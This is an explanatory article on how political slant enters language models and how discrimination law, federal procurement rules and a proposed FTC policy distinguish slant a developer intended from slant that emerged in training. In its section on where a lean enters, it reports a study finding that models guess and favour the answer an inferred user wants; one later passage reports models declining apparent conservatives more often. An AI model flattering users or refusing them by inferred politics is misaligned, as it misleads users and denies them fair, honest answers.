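# Telling intended from emergent political slant in language models with the methods of discrimination law

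## What are intended and emergent slant, and how does a model come to lean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, and their answers on political subjects often favour one side. Most current chatbots lean left in tests. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis which found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented arguments from both sides. Whether anyone intended a given model to lean is a separate question. American courts have long faced a similar problem with employers, whose rules can exclude a group intentionally or unintentionally, and have developed tests to tell the two apart.

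Suppose one user asks a chatbot to defend the Democratic Party's health care policy and gets three detailed paragraphs, while another asks for the same defence of the Republican Party's and gets a few bullet points. Anthropic, which develops Claude, treats such a mismatch as a failure of even-handedness in its post *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, which they class as a right-coded topic, and Islam, which they class as left-coded. The model wrote a ten-point case against Christianity, but it declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead criticised particular laws, movements and practices.

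The bullet points on health care could have come about in two ways. A manager at the developer may have decided that the model should make the Democratic case more fully, and staff wrote example answers to match. Or perhaps nobody at the company ever discussed health care policy, but the training text happened to contain more and longer defences of one position, the people who rated the model's draft answers found such defences more convincing, and the difference remained in the released product. A user who sees only the two answers cannot tell which happened.

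Slant here means a systematic difference in how a model's outputs treat opposing political sides, relative to a stated baseline of neutral behaviour, such as equally deep replies to matched requests. One lopsided answer does not establish slant, because the same prompt can produce a different answer on the next try. Slant is intended if the developer chose it as a goal, and emergent if nobody chose it and it came from the training data or as a side effect of training for something else. Emergent slant that a developer notices and leaves in place falls between the two, and the law has finer categories for such cases.

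Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, compare a gambler who cheats with a loaded die to a class that loads an identical die for an exercise the teacher has announced. The two dice roll the same way but differ in their purpose and in who knows they are loaded, and more rolls would not reveal those differences.

### Where a lean can enter

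In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it web pages, filters it, and trains the model to predict the next word. The result is called a base model. Staff decide which collections to include and which filters to run, but nobody reads the terabytes of text that pass through. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the text behind three openly documented models, Pythia, Falcon 2 and OLMo 3, and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral. Among the rest, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the collection. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the real gap may be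 wider.

Despite differences in filtering, the collections leaned the same way on all eight policy issues that Ceron and colleagues examined. They differed mainly in the strength of their slant on foreign and economic policy. Tightening a quality filter therefore probably does not reverse a corpus's political slant, and an engineer may do it without thinking about politics. The models' stances closely matched those of their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Ceron and colleagues caution that this correlation does not show that a different corpus would have produced a correspondingly different model.

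Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Whoever assembles the examples decides what a good answer looks like, how long it should be and when the model should refuse. Very little of this material is political. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning set, Ceron and colleagues classed 2.27% of the sampled documents as left-leaning and 0.36% as right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by more than six to one, a larger imbalance than in any of the pretraining collections. Someone choosing examples for clarity and usefulness could easily overlook an imbalance in so few documents.

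In the next stage, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their preferences to score any answer. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. The developer decides whom to hire as raters and what to tell them, the raters decide which answer in each pair is better, and the reward model extends their choices to questions that no rater saw.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements matched by topic. All three open-source reward models they tested, which had been trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The team then trained new reward models only to tell truth from falsehood, using science questions, facts from Wikipedia and similar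 material, with explicitly political content removed. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. The researchers had not expected this. They checked whether phrasing shared by false statements and right-leaning ones could explain it, and found support for that idea in only one of their four datasets. The models were small by today's standards and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current products. But the study is a fairly clear example of emergent slant, because the team trained for truthfulness and got a political lean as well.

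*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that a left lean follows from the goals of alignment, the training meant to make models behave in line with human values, because the ethical differences that divide left from right also shape those goals. Fulay and colleagues found that their reward models preferred right-leaning statements on taxes, which counts against a sweeping version of this claim. If a narrower version holds, the slant would still be emergent, but it should not surprise developers.

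Training on approval may also teach a model to guess what its user wants to hear. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes a test in which models had to name the answer the questioner hoped for. With no information about the questioner, they named Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. The figure was 87% when the prompt described the questioner as a progressive Democrat and 19% when it described a conservative Republican. Part of a measured left lean may therefore be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, toward someone the model presumes is a Democrat.

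Many developers also write down how a model should behave. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models on short first-person statements of character, rewarding answers that match them more closely. One sets the goal of giving answers from which "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This is an explicit political goal of neutrality; a guideline that named a side to favour would be the plainest form of intended slant. Developers may not foresee how a guideline will affect answers across thousands of cases. Another of Anthropic's statements rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", and the person or model scoring the answers has to decide what counts as undue.

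Phan and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in training a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat matched political topics alike. Rewarding only balanced framing pushes a model towards hedging and refusal, while rewarding only helpfulness makes it argue uncritically for whatever side the prompt invites. When they combined the two rewards, using roughly 500 prompts for each, the model's score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. A developer can evidently change a model's political behaviour with very little data, at least towards balance.

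A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business deploying the model, places before the user's message. It takes effect at once and requires no training. Anthropic also puts its rules on even-handedness there, and reports that they make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. The instructions are added to everything the model has already learned, so they may not have their full intended effect. A model's answers may also differ from the politics its maker advertises. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions analysis shows* reports that in the Washington Post's test Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, frequently gave left-leaning answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than the other bots tested, but still presented left-leaning arguments more often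 than right-leaning ones.

The last way slant can enter a model's answers is retrieval, where the model searches outside sources and bases its answer on what it finds. The developer chooses the search tool, the model writes the queries, and publishers decide what is available to find. In October 2026 TechCrunch reported on a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

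Those figures don't show whether the sources changed the picks or a lean already in the model shaped the queries. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, thought the choice of search terms was more important than the picks, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. The consumer apps had declined to choose, and OpenAI replied that the test forced a recommendation through a developer interface and does not reflect ChatGPT.

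Stored memory of earlier conversations adds material in much the same way, except that the material comes from the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states, who asked their own accounts the same election questions with memory on and off. Memory moved the answers slightly towards the user's own party, by about 0.10 standard deviations. A developer who adds memory to make answers more relevant has chosen personalisation, and gets a slant that runs left for some users and right for others.

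### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law makes a distinction much like the one between intended and emergent slant. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) describes two ways of breaking it. Disparate treatment means treating some people less favourably because of one of those traits. Proof of a discriminatory motive is critical, although a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. Disparate impact requires no proof of motive. It concerns practices that look neutral but "fall more harshly on one group than another" and that business necessity cannot justify.

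A rule that excludes a group by name is the clearest case of disparate treatment. In 1982 Johnson Controls, a battery maker, barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof that they could not bear children. Fertile men could still take the same risk. The company said it wanted to protect unborn children, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) that a benign motive did not make an explicitly discriminatory rule neutral. Intent in this sense means choosing on the basis of the trait, with or without ill will. By the same reasoning, a developer that told its model to refuse jokes about one party's leaders would have intended the slant, even if its aim was civility.

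The standard example of disparate impact is Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma for jobs outside its Labor department, which was the worst paid and, until 1965, the only one where the company employed Black workers. At the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirement, and the Supreme Court did not overturn that finding. It even noted that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish school. The Court still ruled against Duke Power, because the Civil Rights Act also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and the company could not show that a diploma was related to performing the work. White employees hired before the requirement had been doing those jobs satisfactorily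 without one.

An instruction to favour one party corresponds to the rule at Johnson Controls. A text filter or a truthfulness dataset is closer to the diploma requirement, since it has a respectable purpose and an uneven result that its author may not have foreseen. The analogy is looser for models because the differential treatment can lie in the developer's choices or in the model's own behaviour. The Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to discrimination law for machine-learning researchers, describes a bank's model whose only information about customers is their gender. To keep its errors low, the model will predict a lower income for every woman. It sorts people by gender as openly as Johnson Controls did, but nobody told it to and it has no motive. A language model can do the same with party labels. Slant is intended only if the developer chose it, so unequal treatment by the model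 is not enough to show intent.

The analogy is also limited because an employer makes decisions about applicants, while a chatbot mostly talks to users, and what it treats worse may not be a group of people. In the health care example it is a viewpoint, since a Republican who asked for the Democratic case would get the same three paragraphs as anyone else. In Convovo's test it is a politician. Sometimes it is the user, which is the closest parallel to turning away an applicant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that some models decline the same question more often when the user's biography suggests a conservative.

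Comparison is also harder for political slant than for discrimination. Courts compare people in similar situations. If a company accused two employees of the same theft, for example, a court would ask why it dismissed one and only suspended the other. Political parties dispute whether their health care policies are alike enough to deserve equally strong defences, so a finding of slant depends on the baseline in a way that the finding against Johnson Controls did not.

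## Why do rules on political slant depend on what the developer intended?

No federal statute in the United States requires chatbots to be politically neutral. Instead, the federal government has set conditions for the models its agencies buy and, as a consumer protection authority, proposed to treat some kinds of slant as deception. In both cases it has singled out slant that a developer chose. This is partly for a practical reason: a company can promise that its staff will not set out to favour a party, but it can hardly rule out political side effects from training on terabytes of text. If an agency rejected every model with a measurable lean, it might find none it could buy.

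### The order against "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle applies to both models and developers. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find them.

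Only the order's sentence about developers mentions intent. The truth-seeking principle and the demand for neutral tools describe the model, so an agency could in theory find a breach from the answers alone. If the mismatched answers on health care policy came from the raters' tastes and nobody noticed, the developer did not intentionally encode anything, yet the product is hardly a neutral tool. If a manager required the mismatch and the company published that instruction, the developer may escape the ban on encoding because users can look the judgment up, but the model still isn't neutral. The order does not settle which sentence prevails in such cases.

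The word "manipulate" adds to the uncertainty because it usually implies intent. A contractor could argue that the whole neutrality principle therefore covers only deliberate distortion. But an agency that wanted to drop a model could cite the phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and argue that slanted output is enough to violate the principle.

The examples in the order's preamble have the same ambiguity. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, which the White House attributes to training that put DEI above accuracy. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The White House presents both as cases of ideology built into a model, but it doesn't explain how the refusal came about.

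Trump's order leaves developers some room. It directs the government's budget office to account for technical limitations when writing guidance, and to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A model can also write a conservative opinion piece when a user asks for one, because the order allows political judgments that the user prompted.

### From principle to contract term

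An executive order directs agencies, so its principles apply to developers through contracts. As director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), Vought (2025) set out how in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. From December 2025, agencies must require compliance with both principles in every new solicitation for a language model. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

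Vought repeated the ban on intentional encoding word for word, but the procedures he added mostly start from a model's outputs. Agencies must give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and vendors must offer a channel for feedback about such outputs. Vendors must also supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users and a summary of the model's training and test results. An agency that wants more can ask for records such as system prompts and bias evaluations. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then pays for the model's removal.

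This procedure makes the developer's original intent less important. A vendor whose model picked up a political lean by accident gets a chance to fix it. If the vendor refuses, it is knowingly keeping the lean. Whether that counts as intentional encoding is debatable, but the agency can end the contract over the refusal either way.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, made its rules depend even less on what developers intended. The change came in a clause that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the agency had removed the draft clause's ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", along with most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train,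 and configure" a model to answer factual questions and to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

Reasonable efforts is a standard of care, so an official applying it would ask what precautions a sensible contractor takes and whether this one took them. A company that told its model to distort the facts in favor of one party would presumably fail. So might a company that had no such aim but never tested for slant. A company that tested, found slant and worked to reduce it could comply even if some remained.

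The government kept other powers that do not depend on the contractor's effort. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A careful contractor could therefore still lose business over an accidental lean. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

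Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. She added that GSA can change the requirement only so much because the executive order still applies to it, and that contractors must still supply documentation tied to the unbiased AI principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label content ideological to reject a vendor. Removing intent from the rule has left more to the judgment of whoever designs the government's tests.

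The Pentagon kept the order's principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo in which John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, makes compliance mandatory. Tenaglia supplied three templates: a form for choosing which documents a purchase requires, instructions for bidders on what to submit, and contract language. Military buyers can adapt them to the risk of each purchase. Buyers must obtain enough information to decide whether a model complies, but a reseller may know far less than the developer about why a model answers as it does. A company that sells the same model to a civilian agency and to the Army could have to make reasonable efforts under the first contract and promise not to intentionally encode partisan judgments under the second.

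### The FTC's theory of deceptive steering

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over chatbots that companies sell to the public, which purchasing rules do not cover. That authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to seek comment on a policy statement applying the ban to companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends.

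The theory is based on what customers expect. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC holds that companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to meet users' objectives faithfully and accurately. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, quotes a passage describing truth and accuracy as "in many cases implicit objectives in requests to AI systems". A company that secretly steers its system towards another objective violates this expectation. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer regards as historical injustices.

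The FTC treats the developer's motive as irrelevant. According to the law firm Steptoe, the motives the agency mentions include a developer's own policy preferences, public pressure over politically sensitive answers and a wish to comply with state law. Even training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups may break the law, according to the Reuters report *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026). Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations, are not deceptive on their own, though a company could deceive customers about how often they occur.

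The FTC's theory therefore separates intent from motive, much as the Johnson Controls case did. It requires that the company deliberately chose the objective and concealed it. Emergent slant doesn't fit this theory well. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models for truthfulness, and the models came to prefer left-leaning statements although nobody steered them that way. This preference isn't a hallucination either, because it need not involve a false statement. A company selling such a model would probably not be liable for deceptive steering.

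A developer could still be liable for its advertising. If it marketed the model as politically balanced and the model was not, the claim might mislead customers, whatever caused the slant. The media advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC would not have to show that the claim had fooled any customer.

On this theory, a company may sell a partisan chatbot if it discloses the slant. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the notice must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Gab's Arya would be safe from a charge of concealing its conservatism, but its left-leaning answers might draw the complaint that the product does not match its label.

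### Responses to the proposal

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the agency to adopt the statement in full. It argued that a reasonable consumer would not expect a model advertised as useful and reliable to take "overwhelmingly liberal positions". That argument concerns the positions a model takes, but the FTC's theory also requires that someone put them there deliberately. America First Legal asserted that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to prioritise progressive values, which would meet that requirement.

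The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other organisations, objected that the FTC had not cited any documented case of a consumer deceived because a developer followed civil rights law or a state AI rule. It also disputed the FTC's premise that consumers trust AI systems, citing surveys that show wide distrust. The FTC had relied on one developer's finding that users accept outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. Both findings may be right, since people can say they distrust chatbots and still not check the answers. The committee feared that companies would stop correcting discriminatory systems, such as tenant screening software that rejects Black applicants and accepts similar white ones, because the correction might count as steering.

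Another objection is to the idea of steering itself. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued in a joint comment that there is no unaltered model to which a developer could return. A base model is unsuited to most practical tasks, and post-training always involves human judgment. This is a serious problem for a rule against departing from accuracy, because a question such as whether taxes are too high may have no accurate answer. It is less of a problem for a rule against favouring a party, because an instruction to praise Republicans has a political aim that an instruction to answer in full sentences lacks, even though both are choices.

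Opposition also came from the right. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state AI laws but rejects "algorithmic speech policing" by federal officials. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer, who wrote it, doubted that the FTC could prove deception when most language models already carry disclosures about their outputs. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the agency had confused ideological bias with factual deception in marketing. CyberScoop noted that the statement's footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times but omit Elon Musk's publicly admitted interventions in Grok, which are among the best documented cases of an owner changing a model's answers.

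The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still listed as a proposal in the official record on 31 August, a month after comments closed. Even a final version would not create new legal duties. The FTC would have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court to accept the agency's reading of Section 5.

### Political opinion in discrimination law

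In most of the United States, a Republican who gets worse answers from a language model than a Democrat does is unlikely to have a discrimination claim. Title VII and the other main federal statutes on private employment, housing and lending do not cover political opinion. One federal exception is the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which protects government employees from discrimination over political affiliation. The methods that courts developed for race and sex can help an investigator examine political slant, but a positive finding usually brings no liability under the laws they were developed for.

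Some other jurisdictions protect political allegiance. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act covers political affiliation, which means belonging to or endorsing a party, in areas such as employment, housing and services open to the public. Northern Ireland's Fair Employment and Treatment Order of 1998 protects political opinion and religious belief at work and in the supply of goods and services. It prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, the rough equivalents of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also lists political opinion, but it binds states and applies only to the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights.

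Discrimination laws protect people rather than political positions. If a chatbot company in Belfast refused to serve customers because it thought they were unionists, those customers might have a claim. A claim would be much harder to make if the company's chatbot gave everyone the same weak defence of unionist policy.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate that intent. The state attorney general, who enforces the act, could therefore offer unequal results as part of a case but would also need other evidence, such as an internal instruction. The protected classes come from existing civil rights law, so a lean against one party's policies would normally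 fall outside this prohibition. A separate provision on constitutional rights is stricter about intent and applies only to systems developed or deployed with the sole intent of impairing those rights.

### Whether the First Amendment protects deliberate slant

An intentional political slant may be easier to defend under the US Constitution than an accidental one. The main authority is Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which technology trade groups challenged Florida and Texas laws restricting how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges the posts in a feed. It rejected Texas's aim of correcting a perceived bias, because it is not the government's job "to decide what counts as the right balance of private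 expression".

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It points out that OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out what ChatGPT should refuse and what kinds of sources should support its factual answers. Platforms' moderation guidelines contain similar judgments, which the Court treated as editorial. If the comparison holds, an instruction to favour one party is an editorial policy, and the government may not punish a company for having it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the FTC's plan to ordering newspapers that claim to report the truth either to change their editorial practices or to print a persistent disclaimer about their ideology.

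Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. How well this reply works depends on what the company said. Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot has no political preferences but uses the system prompt to instruct the model to promote one party. The advertisement is a false claim about a product, and the three groups accept that the FTC may act against false claims. They argue that the remedy is to withdraw the claim and leave the chatbot as it is. If the developer has only called its product "helpful", the FTC has to read a promise of neutrality into that word, and its case looks much more like an objection to the chatbot's politics.

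The government has more freedom when it buys models than when it regulates them. The same three groups concede that Executive Order 14319 may well be permissible for models the government buys, since it can generally decide what speech to adopt as its own. They object to using the order's list of disfavoured ideas to regulate private products.

The First Amendment also gives less protection when a model makes decisions about people. The ACLU distinguishes a chatbot's essays from software that sorts applicants for jobs, homes or credit, because discrimination in those decisions is conduct that the law can regulate. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let disparate impact claims proceed against a company whose screening tools had handled more than a hundred of the plaintiff's unsuccessful job applications. If a model marked down applicants for volunteering with one party, that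 would also be conduct the law could regulate, although in most states no discrimination law forbids it.

It is also unclear whether anyone is speaking when a model answers. In a separate opinion in Moody, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what is hateful. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling at an early stage of Garcia v. Character Technologies, was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. If First Amendment protection depends on a human choice, intended slant has a better claim to it than emergent slant. A developer would then want to show that it chose the slant when invoking editorial freedom, but that it did not when trying to avoid the FTC's theory.

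Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that users have their own right to receive information, whatever kind of source it comes from. If courts agree, the Constitution could protect even slant the developer did not intend, so the developer's intent would matter less.

The groups also think some disclosure rules could survive a constitutional challenge. The government may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A system prompt already exists as text, so having to publish it would not force a company to describe its own beliefs, as having to admit ideological objectives would. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. A published prompt would reveal an explicit instruction to favour one side, but not a lean the model acquired in training.

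## What counts as intent, and how do courts prove it?

A developer can know that a decision will tilt its model politically without wanting the tilt. American courts treat wanting and knowing differently, and the leading case on this concerned government jobs in Massachusetts. The state ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran who passed, and veterans kept that advantage for life. More than 98% of the veterans were men. Helen Feeney scored well in several exams but kept losing places on the hiring lists to male veterans with lower marks. She sued, arguing that the harm to women was so inevitable that the state must have intended it.

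In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), Helen Feeney challenged Massachusetts's hiring preference for veterans. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that legislators must have known that most veterans were men, but it ruled against her because a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The decision maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. The trial court had found, and Feeney conceded, that Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans. Justice John Paul Stevens added that the preference had put 1,867,000 men at a disadvantage as well as 2,954,000 women, which he thought refuted the claim that its purpose was to favour men.

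Foresight still counts as evidence of intent. When a rule's harm to a group is this inevitable, the Court wrote in a footnote, a judge can strongly infer that the harm was desired. The history of the law in Feeney's case pointed against that inference, because legislators had always offered the preference to "any person" who was a veteran. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that a legislature that wants to help one group may also want to hold another back, and that judges can seldom establish that a law had a single purpose. When the foreseeable harm falls so heavily on one sex, he would have required the state to prove that sex played no part.

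### Five degrees of intent

In the health care example, the model's fuller defence of the Democratic policy could have arisen in at least five ways. The table shows how a US court applying Feeney's definition of intent would probably decide each one.

| How the slant arose | Example | Intentional? |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as a goal | A manager tells staff to make the Democratic case more fully | Yes |
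| Foreseen as the price of another goal | Engineers expect a filter against medical misinformation to remove more right-leaning pages, and use it anyway | No, though their foresight is evidence |
| Discovered and left in place | A test before release reveals the mismatch, and the company releases the model unchanged | Depends on why |
| Unforeseen | Raters reward detailed answers, and nobody expects a political effect | No |
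| Inherited from data | The web text already contained fuller defences of the Democratic policy | No |

A manager who asks for a slightly fuller case for the Democrats intends the slant as much as one who asks for propaganda. The Court in Feeney refused to grade intent by the size of the preference and asked only whether the forbidden purpose influenced the decision. That purpose does not have to be the only one, so the slant is intentional even if the manager wanted clearer answers as well as to help the Democrats.

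The misinformation filter is more contested, because the engineers knew what would happen. A recent decision shows how courts treat a rule that predictably harms one group but has another purpose. Christian Brothers Automotive, a chain of repair shops, grants franchises only to Christians. It turned down Evan Domanic, who is Jewish by both ancestry and religion, and he sued under a statute that forbids racial but not religious discrimination. In *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation*, Judge Duncan (2026), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, found no evidence that the policy was a façade for excluding ethnic Jews, at least two of whom held franchises. The engineers could defend their filter in the same way if it also removed left-leaning pages with false medical claims. If they had exempted those pages, the goal of removing misinformation would start to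 look like a façade.

Slant that a company discovers and leaves in place is the hardest to classify. Feeney's definition of intent includes a course of action that is "reaffirmed", and each new release is a fresh decision, so a company that knows about the slant can no longer claim it was unaware. But knowing about the slant isn't enough to establish intent. A company that releases the model unchanged because retraining would delay it by a month acts in spite of the slant, while one whose executive sees the test results and is pleased with them acts at least partly because of it.

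A company's other corrections can help to show whether it chose to leave a problem alone or was unable to fix it. *Counterfactual fairness* discusses an Italian ruling on a food delivery platform whose software ranked riders partly by their attendance. The software ignored most reasons for missing work, but evidence at trial showed that the company did adjust the scores of riders who had an accident at work or whose app had failed. The court concluded that ignoring the other reasons was a deliberate design choice and not a technical limitation. A developer that corrected every lean to the right within a week, but left the health care mismatch alone for a year, could not easily claim that it had been unable to fix the mismatch. It could still say that it had other priorities, and an investigator would have to check whether that was true.

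Unforeseen slant arises from something the developer does, as when truthfulness training gave Fulay and colleagues' reward models a left lean. Inherited slant is already present in material that other people wrote, perhaps with political aims of their own. Feeney's complaint was similar. The armed forces had long restricted the enlistment of women, and she argued that Massachusetts was passing that exclusion on to its civil service. The Court replied that the military's history of discrimination was "not on trial". By that reasoning, a developer doesn't take on the intentions of everyone whose writing it trains on, unless it picked the writing for its politics.

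### Direct discrimination in the UK and the EU

British and European courts put less weight on what the decision maker wanted. In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a council let people over the state pension age use its swimming pool for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so when Peter James and his wife, both 61, went swimming, he had to pay 75 pence and she got in free. The council meant to help people on low incomes. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still found direct discrimination, because James would have got in free but for his sex.

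American courts would probably reach the same result for a rule that used sex so openly, as the Johnson Controls case suggests. The two legal systems differ more when nobody wrote such a rule. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, points out that in the UK an employee has a direct discrimination claim if a manager's implicit bias affected the outcome, even if the manager was unaware of it. The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters because an employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing an objective justification. In most employment cases, that defence isn't available for direct discrimination, which is allowed only under a narrow exception for genuine requirements of the job.

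Most legal scholars had assumed that biased algorithms discriminate only indirectly. But *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that some bias in widely used systems may be direct discrimination. A system can discriminate directly without using the trait by name, much as pension age stood in for sex in the swimming pool case. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests for such cases: whether a piece of information can serve as a proxy for the trait, and whether the algorithm uses it as one.

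This approach could change the answer for several rows of the table. For example, some models in *Framing the Narrative* refused apparent conservatives more often. Northern Ireland's law protects political opinion, so a user there might argue that such a model had treated conservatives worse on that ground, even if the pattern came entirely from web text. But a US court would want to know what the developer was trying to do.

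Other scholars tie direct discrimination more closely to the decision maker's reasons. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, suggest that it occurs when someone treats a person badly and regards that person's protected trait as a reason to do so. A developer who never thought about its users' politics would not meet this definition. It is unclear whether a model can regard anything as a reason in this sense.

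The American definition is more useful for deciding whether slant was intended, because it concerns what the developer chose. Intent is also harder to prove under this definition than in James, where the court needed only the council's price list and two people's ages.

### McDonnell Douglas: making the decision maker explain

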